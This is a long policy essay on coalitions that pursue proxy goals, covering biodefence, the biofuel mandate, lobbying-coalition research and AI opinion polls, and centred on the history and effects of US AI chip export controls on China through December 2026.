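COVID-19 tested both the stockpile and the research. The government had released about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out small particles, during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 it had around 12 million usable ones, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year. The New York Times reported in 2021 that, for most of the previous decade, nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget had instead gone to anthrax vaccine from a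 single company, Emergent BioSolutions. This looks much like capture, although officials had reason to fear another anthrax attack.

The vaccine effort went much better. In 2006 Congress had created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to help companies develop products against attacks and pandemics. In 2020 it had the staff and contracting powers to fund several COVID-19 vaccines at once. The Defense Department's research agency had also offered Moderna up to $25 million in 2013 for early work on medicines made from messenger RNA, the technology behind its COVID-19 vaccine. Regulators authorised the first American vaccines 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Biodefence contributed to this speed, as did decades of ordinary medical research and billions of dollars in emergency money.

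Even a vaccine bought to defend against a single weapon could help against a natural outbreak. The government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine in case of an attack, and it also worked against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. But officials had let about 20 million doses expire and had only a few thousand ready when the outbreak began.

### When did the second aim survive?

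The biofuel mandate lost most of its climate aim because those who backed it for security reasons could get everything they wanted without any climate benefit. Biodefence kept more of its public health aim because officials couldn't know which germ an attacker would choose. They therefore had a security reason to pay for methods that work against many diseases, including natural ones. Where officials thought they knew the germ, as with anthrax, they bought products with little other use.

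The campaign for AIDS treatment never depended on security officials. Patients' groups, doctors and religious charities would have kept asking for treatment even if the Security Council had lost interest. Climate campaigners, by contrast, had far less influence over the fuel mandate than corn growers did, and many came to oppose it.

Better drafting alone might not have saved the climate aim. The cellulosic target was a legal minimum of the kind that would have protected the advocates in the worked example, but producers couldn't meet it, so the EPA waived almost all of it. Regulators could likewise waive a requirement that AI developers prove their systems safe by a method nobody had yet invented, especially if some group were already profiting well from the rest of the law.

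## Do coalitions of unlike partners win, and do their policies last?

The test ban, the ozone treaty and the biofuel mandate are famous cases, but few people write histories of coalitions that achieved nothing. Political scientists have tried to correct for this by counting failures as well as successes. Their results suggest that having unlike partners somewhat improves a bill's chances, at least when many other groups are also fighting over it. There is less evidence on whether these coalitions' policies last, and it comes mostly from case studies.

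### Which bills get past a committee

Most bills in Congress die in committee, usually because the chair never gives them any time. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) examined 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 to see what kind of support got a bill past this stage. He used records from MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks which organisations publicly support or oppose each bill and assigns each organisation one of 430 codes for its industry or cause. He measured diversity as the number of different codes among a bill's supporters minus the number among its opponents. Three drug companies count as one interest, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group count as three.

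Lorenz then compared bills that were alike in topic, number of cosponsors, and the sponsor's party and committee seat. An increase in diversity from one standard deviation below average to one above, or about 18 more kinds of interest, raised the chance of committee action by 9.3 percentage points. Campaign contributions from the interests involved made no clear difference. Outnumbering opponents by a wider margin seemed to lower the chance, by 10.8 points for the same two-standard-deviation increase.

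His coefficients can be used to estimate roughly how new supporters would affect a bill that has a 20% chance of committee action and already has more supporters than opponents. Ten more supporters, each from a new industry or cause, would raise the chance to between 23% and 24%, while ten more from industries already supporting the bill would lower it to about 18%. These effects are modest compared with that of sponsorship, since a bill from a majority-party member of the committee had about 12 times the odds of one from a minority-party member who was not on it. For bills from the minority party, the effect of diversity was not statistically significant.

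A coalition's diversity mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and the White House, as Lorenz explains in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*. He thinks committee chairs treat a diverse coalition as a sign that a bill could survive later votes, and that this sign is more useful when it is hard to pass anything.

There are two reasons for caution about cause and effect. First, MapLight covers only the roughly 9% of introduced bills that advance or make the news, and committees approved 21% of its bills compared with 7% of all bills. Lorenz argues that this probably makes the effects look smaller than they are. Second, groups may support a bill because they expect it to advance. Lorenz controlled for the total number of groups lobbying and knew of no evidence that new kinds of supporters systematically arrive as a bill advances, but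 he could not observe what lobbyists expected.

The data also don't record why anyone supported a bill. MapLight's codes separate foreign policy hawks from doves, so an AI safety group and a hawkish think tank would probably count as a diverse pair, but so would two groups with different codes that supported the bill for the same reasons.

### When unlike partners are a burden

European evidence shows that a mix of partners can also hurt a coalition. Junk (2019), in *When Diversity Works*, studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Coalitions that mixed different types of interest, such as companies and campaign groups, got what they wanted significantly more often than uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but did worse on issues that attracted few.

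Junk's explanation is that unlike partners have to work to agree on a position, and each risks its reputation by being seen with the other. On a crowded issue the effort and risk are worthwhile because politicians fear a backlash if they act without broad support, and because the pressure makes partners cooperate. On a quiet issue few people care how broad the support is, so the coalition gets little in return.

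This fits Lorenz's result better than it may seem to, because MapLight focuses on newsworthy bills, so he mostly studied the kind of issue on which Junk also found an advantage. Unlikely allies may be less useful in AI policy, though, because many proxy goals are technical measures that few lobbyists follow, such as a rule about serial numbers. A safety group might do better on those by working with engineers who already agree with it, and save the unlikely allies for a public fight.

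Agencies also make much of the policy on chips and models, and they may respond to a different kind of variety in coalitions. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed comments that organisations had co-signed on nearly 350 proposed federal rules. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different types of organisation, but not from coalitions that were merely bipartisan or dominated by business. An alliance between a Republican and a Democratic advocacy group may strike a journalist as unusual yet give an agency no new information.

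Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a study of lobbying before the American welfare reform of 1996, argues that groups representing poor people make up for their lack of money by finding varied partners. These partners bring different skills and contacts. Legislators also find the partners' agreement more convincing because they know that such groups would not normally work together.

In one fight from that period, such an alliance won only on the provision its members agreed about. Conservatives wanted a "family cap", which would deny extra benefits to mothers who had another child while on welfare. Women's groups and charities opposed it because it would make poor children poorer, and anti-abortion groups opposed it because they feared it would lead to more abortions. In September 1995 the Senate removed the cap from its bill, and the final law left the matter to the states. But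 the law still ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, and about twenty states had family caps by the end of the decade.

Such alliances may be harder to build now than in 2014, the date of the most recent bills Lorenz studied. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (Grossmann 2025), the political scientist Jesse Crosson describes American interest groups lining up behind one party and taking positions outside their expertise to keep their partisan allies happy.

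### Does mentioning a co-benefit change minds?

Research on climate policy seems to give two opposite answers. The psychologist Paul Bain and colleagues surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries for *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2016). People who thought acting on climate change would bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, were more willing to act themselves. These beliefs predicted willingness about as well as thinking climate change was important, and they predicted it even among people who doubted climate change was real.

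Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested whether such arguments change people's support. In two experiments with 1,664 Americans, participants read a randomly assigned justification for climate policy based on climate risk, jobs and innovation, community, or health. The average effects on support were very weak and not statistically significant. Among people who did not think climate change was serious, some of the larger estimates were negative, but these could easily be due to chance.

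Both results can be right because Bain and colleagues measured beliefs that people already held, whereas Bernauer and McGrath measured the effect of reading a paragraph. Suppose each extra point of belief in co-benefits adds 0.4 points to a person's willingness to act. If the paragraph raises belief by only 0.05 points, willingness rises by 0.02, which is too little for a survey of this size to detect. The beliefs in the 24-country survey also may not have affected willingness to act, since people who already want a policy tend to think well of all its effects.

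Bernauer and McGrath suggest that most people had heard these arguments many times before the experiment, so hearing one again made little difference. They expect framing to work better on people who know little about a subject or have weak opinions about it. Their experiments also cannot rule out small effects. If they divided their participants evenly, 200 to 300 people read each text, enough to reliably detect a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation, but not a shift half that size.

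They conclude that policymakers should keep climate risk as the main justification, because promoting other reasons takes time and attention that could go to climate risk. This is good advice about reframing, but it is a weak argument against proxy goals, which rely on what a measure does for the partner. The result is more worrying for advocates whose measures deliver little of the co-benefit they advertise.

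### Messages about AI

Opinions on AI may be easier to move. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) note that AI has not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans that a message about AI's environmental benefits lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies. So a single text can shift opinion about AI policy, including in the direction safety advocates do not want.

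There is less agreement about which arguments increase support for regulation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find an AI takeover too remote from their own experience. The researchers, who work for campaign and communications organisations, want to use everyday worries to create demand for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. This is a proxy strategy aimed at voters. But parents in 1963 were satisfied with clean milk, and a parent who wants safer chatbots for children may similarly be satisfied with an age limit.

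However, arguments about catastrophic risk can also persuade people. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful and hopeful messages about existential risk from AI both raised support for regulation, and the hopeful ones raised it more. Focus groups suggest a way to combine catastrophic risk with present concerns. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) began with a plan to raise people's present concerns about AI first and then move on to catastrophe, and found that the message also needed a real example of harm to make the catastrophe plausible. Participants still mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the script had itself brought up science fiction. Focus groups have no control group, so they are better for finding ideas than for measuring effects.

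The evidence on security arguments is even weaker, and it is not encouraging. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, a 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, found majority support for AI oversight in every version of the question, but support was lowest, at 59%, for national-security testing of the most capable models. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 78% preferred mandatory safety and security standards to no regulation. These questions described different measures, so the gap may have little to do with the security argument. A proper test would offer everyone the same rule and vary only the reason given for it.

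The same poll casts doubt on the idea that voters have to be approached indirectly, since 84% agreed that Congress should make sure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, a survey of 1,741 registered voters in February 2026, found that most preferred rules even if America might lose its lead. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite surveys from 2025 in which people ranked AI well below war, unemployment and climate change. The case for security partners therefore depends less on what voters believe than on who is willing to spend time and political capital on AI.

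### What made reforms hold

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several American reforms for years after Congress passed them. He chose reforms that promised broad public benefits at the expense of narrower interests, and found that only some lasted.

Airline deregulation lasted. A 1978 law phased out federal control of fares and routes and, at the end of 1984, abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency in charge of them. By then airlines had rebuilt their networks around hub airports and new companies had entered the market. Restoring the old system would have required recreating the agency and persuading companies to abandon what they had built.

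The Tax Reform Act of 1986 did not last nearly as well. It lowered tax rates and paid for this by closing loopholes, but left Congress free to create new ones. Lobbyists soon asked for them, and no organised group gained enough from a simple tax code to fight back. Similarly, a 1996 farm law replaced subsidies tied to crop prices with fixed payments that were supposed to decline. But when prices fell in 1998, Congress sent farmers emergency aid, and in 2002 it brought price-linked subsidies back. The reform had left the farm lobby and the committees that served it intact.

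Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts when it breaks up the arrangements that supported the old policy and leads people to make investments that depend on the new one. Broad support when a reform passes is not enough, since the 1986 tax law had plenty from both parties and its reforms still did not last. His explanation is persuasive, but he based it on a small number of cases whose outcomes he already knew.

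If he is right, a chip rule's survival depends more on its design than on how many groups endorsed it. Once chipmakers have built location checks into every product, repealing the requirement saves them little. A budget for inspectors involves no similar investment by industry, and Congress can cut it in any year.

### A test in 2025

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was a better test of this kind of theory because its supporters made their prediction in advance. The law offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make their parts. No Republican in Congress voted for it, but many of its supporters expected the jobs to protect it from a later Republican government. By several counts, more than three-quarters of the investment companies then announced was in districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter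 defending the energy credits.

Four months later nearly all of them voted for a budget law that cut the credits sharply. It ended the credit of up to $7,500 for new electric cars in September 2025, seven years early. To qualify, wind and solar projects had to begin construction by July 2026 or be running by the end of 2027. The House passed the law by 218 votes to 214, so a few of the letter's signatories could have stopped it. But it also extended President Trump's tax cuts, and voting against it would have meant defying him and their party over one part of a large bill.

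Local benefits did have some effect. Senators from Alaska and from Iowa, which gets more than half its electricity from wind, helped to remove a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects and to give developers the extra year to begin construction. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy and batteries survived into the 2030s, with new restrictions on Chinese suppliers. Those technologies had Republican supporters who valued reliable power and domestic industry, regardless of their views on climate change. The credits had also been in place for only three years, and many of the promised factories had not yet been built, so the credits supported far fewer jobs than the announcements implied.

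The 21 Republicans wanted the credits, but they wanted other things more. So advocates of AI rules need partners who will want the policy more than anything else on the day of the vote.

A policy can also survive without still serving its original aim. The 2025 law extended the credit for clean transport fuels by two years, to the end of 2029, so a study that counted surviving provisions would count it as a success. But the law also required the government to stop counting emissions from indirect changes in land use, such as clearing forest elsewhere to replace crops used for fuel. This makes it easier for corn ethanol to qualify as clean, even though its emissions have not changed.

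## What have chip export controls done for AI safety?

Export controls on AI chips are the largest test so far of a proxy goal in AI policy. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, mainly for military and economic reasons, though some supporters hoped the controls would also make AI safer. The controls have probably kept Chinese developers further behind American ones than they would otherwise be, but there is much less evidence that anyone has used the extra time to develop AI more carefully. When President Trump's officials decided in 2025 that selling chips to China would serve America better, concern about catastrophic AI did almost nothing to stop them.

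### How the rules worked

Making advanced AI chips depends on a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. All of them rely on some American software, parts or tools, which let the United States claim authority over foreign sales too, by requiring an American licence for advanced chips made anywhere with American technology.

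The October 2022 rules had two main parts. One restricted the machines, parts and American staff that Chinese factories needed to make advanced chips. The other required a licence, which officials would normally refuse, for any chip that reached two thresholds at once. The threshold for calculation was a score of 4,800, where

score = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

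The other threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips. These links matter because developers train large models on thousands of linked chips. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a licence. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

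In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed threshold and also began to count performance per square millimetre, so that customers could not get around the limit by combining many small chips. Many chips with scores as low as 2,400 now needed permission. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores 2,368. The H20 does arithmetic too slowly to be good for training, but it runs finished models well because it moves data in and out of memory faster than the much more powerful H100.

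| Nvidia chip | Calculation score | Link speed (GB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025, licensed again from that summer |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case licences from 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | 1,800 | No sales |

BIS could make the 2023 changes quickly because it can set the thresholds without a new act of Congress. The ozone treaty benefited from a similar power, but the next administration used BIS's power to loosen the rules.

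### Why officials wanted them

BIS justified the 2022 rules by citing China's use of advanced computing for weapons, military planning and surveillance, and did not mention loss of control of AI. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible". That aim goes well beyond keeping chips out of weapons and is hard to separate from economic rivalry. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the Biden administration, which had just won billions of dollars from Congress for American chip factories, had by then erased the line between economic interest and national security.

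A smaller group supported the controls out of concern about catastrophic AI. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay for people who work on AI policy, presents their reasoning. It argues that existential risk grows as more people gain control of powerful AI, and that the controls keep that number down. The essay acknowledges that China hawks and protectionists support the same policy for other reasons.

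### The people behind the rules

Several officials who worked on the chip rules came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, whose main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), was worried about catastrophic AI. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start CSET in 2019. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the American intelligence services and had earlier worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. He joined the White House in 2021 and left to run the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, three months before the rules came out. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan also went from CSET to the White House, where they worked on technology and China. Chhabra later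 joined Anthropic, which supports the controls and also benefits when they hold back its Chinese competitors.

These people were open about their interests. Open Philanthropy publicly described its grant to CSET as part of its work on the risks of advanced AI, and said that good advice to policymakers could affect how well the technology turns out. In 2023, Matheny told the Senate that AI posed grave security risks and suggested, among other measures, building controls into chips to stop people from training large models without safeguards.

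Khan's published arguments were more conventional. In 2020 he and Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford, proposed restricting China's purchases of chipmaking machines so that it would remain dependent on democracies for advanced chips. Democracies could then keep selling chips to most Chinese customers but refuse to supply the army and the surveillance agencies. They presented the policy as a matter of security and human rights, whatever they thought about the longer term.

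The controls also had causes outside the network. The first Trump administration had already cut off the Chinese technology company Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China. In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt recommended keeping China at least two generations behind in chipmaking. Its members included Matheny, but also technology executives with no known interest in AI catastrophe. CSET had spent years working out which machines and chips mattered most, so its former staff probably had more influence over the design of the rules than over the decision to have them.

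### How far behind is China?

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. We don't know how much of this gap the controls caused, because America also led before 2022 and we can't observe how China would have done without the controls.

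Chinese developers give the best evidence that chips matter. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

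China has not made enough chips of its own to replace those the controls block. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls in Biden's White House, later forecast that all the chips Huawei made in 2026 would have about 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. McGuire is defending his own policy, but even a figure several times higher would leave China far short. The restrictions on chipmaking machines are probably a large part of the reason, because without ASML's best equipment Chinese factories waste more of what they make. Huawei got around those restrictions too, by using front companies to get TSMC to manufacture parts for what may have been a million or more of its chips.

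Smuggling has weakened the controls further. Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. By the performance score in the export rules, an H20 has about 15% of the computing power of an H100 or H200. If most of the smuggled chips were in the H100's class, they had as much computing power as about three million H20s, while analysts put legal sales of the H20 in 2024 at around one million. So smuggling may have given China more training capacity than Nvidia's legal sales did.

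Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them in. BIS did not act against this until November 2026, when it announced an emergency rule meant to stop companies based in China and other embargoed countries from training advanced models in foreign data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that data centres and exporters must now investigate who owns or controls their customers. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences because officials think chips are especially likely to be diverted from those countries.

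Some critics say DeepSeek's success proves that the whole effort failed, but a control can slow a developer down without stopping it. In January 2025 the company released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. Phenomenal World argues that if DeepSeek obeyed the controls, then good AI does not need America's best chips, and if it used smuggled ones, the controls do not work. DeepSeek said that it had trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s, which Nvidia had designed, like the A800, to get around the 2022 rules. Liang's complaint suggests that the company would have done a good deal more with ten times as many chips, which would mean that the controls did slow it down.

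### Would a longer lead make anyone more careful?

The most common safety argument for the controls is that they provide more time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a January 2026 essay that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer that they could use to build powerful AI more carefully and still finish first.

A rough calculation shows how an advantage in chips turns into time. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If a rival has access to only 1/*d* as much computing power and everything else is equal, its lag in years is

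lag = ln *d* / ln 5

A rival with a third of the computing power is then eight months behind, and one with a tenth is 17 months behind. If Chinese developers had only Huawei's chips, McGuire's 4% would mean *d* = 25 and a lag of two years. The measured gap of seven months corresponds to a disadvantage of only about 2.6 to one. But other things are not equal, because Chinese developers can use smuggled and rented chips, read published research, and train their models on the output of American ones. Some of these shortcuts would remain available even with perfect enforcement, so better controls would lengthen the lead by less than the formula suggests.

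It is harder to get any company to use its lead over China to slow down for safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are much closer to each other than any of them is to China. A company that stopped for six months to test a model would lose ground to its American competitors first, and chip controls don't prevent that. Amodei argues that democracies can manage competition between their own companies by law, but no American law makes the companies slow down together, and the president has shown little interest in one. PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he accepted the need for some regulation without giving specifics, blamed warnings about the speed of AI on unnamed "negative forces", and said he did not want to give up America's edge over China.

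A lead could still be useful as a reserve of time. If a model did something alarming in 2027, a government seven months ahead would have more room to order a halt than one a month ahead. This benefit depends on the government noticing the danger, having the power to act and being willing to let the lead shrink. People who supported the controls to stay as far ahead as possible would have strong reason to oppose a halt.

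### Would fewer countries have dangerous AI?

The case for limiting the number of developers is that each additional one is another chance for someone to be careless, and that rules are easier to negotiate among three companies than among thirty. The chip controls have made it more expensive to compete from China, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others still build models not far behind the leaders.

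These companies also publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The number of organisations able to train a strong model may fall while the number able to use one keeps growing. The number of users matters more for misuse by criminals, while loss of control depends more on how many developers there are and how careful they are. A policy that selects developers by nationality helps only if American companies turn out to be more careful.

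*Export Controls Are AI Safety* concedes part of this. People may agree that it would be safer for fewer actors to control advanced AI and still disagree about who those actors should be, so American researchers should not expect their Chinese colleagues to welcome the controls. The essay also doubted that limiting China's most advanced models was necessary for safety yet, because the models of the time seemed well short of dangerous. This view was reasonable when AI gave criminals little help, but it has become harder to defend.

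### Something to bargain with

If China needs American chips, the United States could also offer access to them in return for an agreement to limit dangerous AI. Countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear power under a similar bargain.

So far Washington has used this leverage for purposes other than AI safety. American officials linked the resumption of H20 chip sales to China in July 2025 to China's exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. In September 2026 Senator Chuck Schumer complained that Trump was the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls" to China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Schumer wanted to protect America's lead and did not propose trading chips for safety either. Because access to chips is useful in every negotiation, the government is likely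 to offer it in the most urgent one, and settling trade disputes usually seems more urgent than preventing a catastrophe that has not happened.

The offer is also worth less than it was. After the US allowed H20 sales again, the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chip and then told them to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, to build up its own chip industry. Chinese developers still want the chips, as the smuggling shows, but their government won't give up anything for them unless it wants them too.

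Zilan Qian, a researcher who has written about how Chinese experts see these policies, objects that the controls damage trust. When Americans describe a policy aimed at China as "AI safety", Chinese listeners may conclude that other safety proposals are also disguised attempts to hold their country back. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, written in reply, accepts that containment makes cooperation harder but argues that it is still possible, since different organisations can work on each. An agreement made in November 2024, two years into the controls, gives this some support. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement was modest and required little of either side, so it is weak evidence about whether China would accept inspections of its data centres.

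### A start on monitoring?

Officials can see from export licences who is buying chips, and later rules have added checks on data centres and their customers. Like location checks, these measures cover only chips that go abroad. The controls also give China a reason to replace chips that America can monitor with chips that it can't, so controls that block sales more effectively may eventually cover less of China's computing power.

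The security partners and the safety advocates want different policies on renting computing power to China. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests selling China no chips but giving its companies broad access to rented computing, with some checks for dangerous uses. An American cloud provider could see roughly how much computing a customer was using and could cut off access, which it could not do with chips in China. Renting is therefore clearly better than selling for someone worried about loss of control, but it is just another loophole for someone who wants China to have weaker AI. BIS's November 2026 rule and the defence bill before Congress both treat it as a loophole.

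### Another theory of winning

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published its most ambitious export control, the "AI diffusion" rule, which sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely, countries such as China could buy none, and most others had national limits, which their companies could exceed by meeting security standards. The rule also covered the weights of some advanced models. Nvidia and several friendly governments objected, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The diffusion rule, which never took full effect, was the closest the export controls came to a worldwide system for tracking where computing power went.

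In April the same administration had tightened the controls by stopping sales of the H20. It reversed itself in July after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied the president. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, explained that America should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning its chips and the software that runs on them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's calculation score, in return for 25% of the revenue.

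Biden's officials had measured success by how far China lagged behind, while Lutnick and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, measured it by how much of the world used American technology. Both groups could describe their policy as beating China. The government's share of the revenue also gave it a small financial reason to approve more sales. The Commerce Department's conditions for the H200 covered matters such as volumes, military users and checks on the chips, but did not require buyers to show that they would test their models for dangerous abilities.

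Opponents of the change made little use of the safety argument. A group of security experts, including officials from Trump's first term, wrote to Lutnick calling the H20 decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's economic and military edge. That was probably the right argument for the audience, but it meant that no one defended long-term AI safety in the debate that mattered.

China bought few of the more powerful chips. Nvidia received licences for the H200 in May 2026, but Roll Call reports that these sales brought in less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December, though it still earned $2.4 billion in a quarter from less advanced chips in China.

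### The case for selling

Huang argues that a ban gives the world's largest semiconductor market to Chinese companies whose products can now do much of what Nvidia's do. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* reports that he considers worries about military use overblown. Sacks fears that Huawei would use profits from a protected home market to expand abroad, and that other countries would then run their AI on Chinese hardware. He has also played down smuggling, saying that the servers are two-ton racks, too big to hide in a briefcase and easy for inspectors to count.

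Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China, so Chinese developers will buy Nvidia's chips in addition to Huawei's, and each sale will add to China's total. China was also trying to make its own chips long before 2022 and is unlikely to stop because Nvidia's are available. Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diverted AI chips, but according to Faisal, he acknowledged before the Senate in December 2026 that computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China. Nvidia says that the Chinese military has not bought its chips, but the New York Times reported in June 2026 that the military had been openly seeking them since 2019.

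One argument for selling chips to China deserves more attention from people concerned with long-term safety. A China that depended on American chips would be easier to monitor and pressure than one with a complete chip industry of its own. Khan and Flynn made a similar argument in 2020, but they wanted to restrict chipmaking machines tightly and refuse chips to dangerous users. Dependence is useful only to a government that is prepared to cut off supply. Lutnick also weakened his version by announcing it on television. The word "addicted", which recalled the opium trade, offended Chinese officials, who soon told developers to buy elsewhere.

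### The fight in Congress

In 2025 the Senate tried to restrain the new policy by including the Gain AI Act in its version of the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before Chinese ones. The House's version did not include it, and Nvidia got the measure removed from the final bill with the White House's support. Senator Jim Banks, the act's sponsor, says the company spent $5 million lobbying against it.

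In July 2026 senators prepared to add three stronger measures to that year's defence bill. China's embassy objected at once, and its spokesman said that disrupting supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A trade association that includes Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google urged congressional leaders to leave out the Chip Security Act, arguing that foreign customers would stop trusting American products. Anthropic was the notable exception among the large AI companies in not lobbying against the measures. The bill then stalled until after the November elections.

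The politics changed with a scandal on 12 November, when Huang resigned from Nvidia after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought many Nvidia chips. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped to smuggle chips, which the company denies. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, once Trump had assured it that Huang was no risk to national security, according to *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026). Huang told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information.

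The three measures already had support from both parties, so the scandal did not create the coalition. But the Gain AI Act had also been in a Senate bill and still failed. Senator Tim Scott, whose committee had to approve the chip measures, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes the change to new criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export law. This is plausible, because the arguments about China had hardly changed since July.

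The House published the final text on 8 December. As Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, and Faisal describe them, the measures would do the following:

| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and require licences for remote access |
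| Chip Security Act | Require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they export |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling China more kinds of chipmaking machines, with 150 days to bring their rules into line |

Negotiators had softened the MATCH Act so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. The earlier version would have banned servicing outright. As of 9 December, neither chamber had voted on the final text, though the House could do so within days. Some Republicans thought the chip measures might have enough support to override a veto.

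### Did the safety rationale protect anything?

The restrictions on chipmaking machines and on Nvidia's best chips survived Trump's change of policy. Both had strong defenders for reasons other than AI safety. Hawks in Congress wanted to keep China weak, and Trump wanted America to keep the best chips. The restrictions on the H20 and H200 had fewer supporters in government once Trump changed his mind, and the argument that slower Chinese progress might help prevent a catastrophe did not save them. Making that argument more loudly probably would not have helped, because neither Lutnick nor Sacks accepted its premise.

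Safety advocates may have contributed less directly. Groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund kept supporting chip legislation after the administration lost interest, so Congress had detailed bills ready when the scandal broke. This work is useful, and it needs people who care about a policy during the years when it has little political support. But those groups won support with evidence about smuggling and the Chinese army, and the resulting bill does not require anyone to use America's lead for safety.

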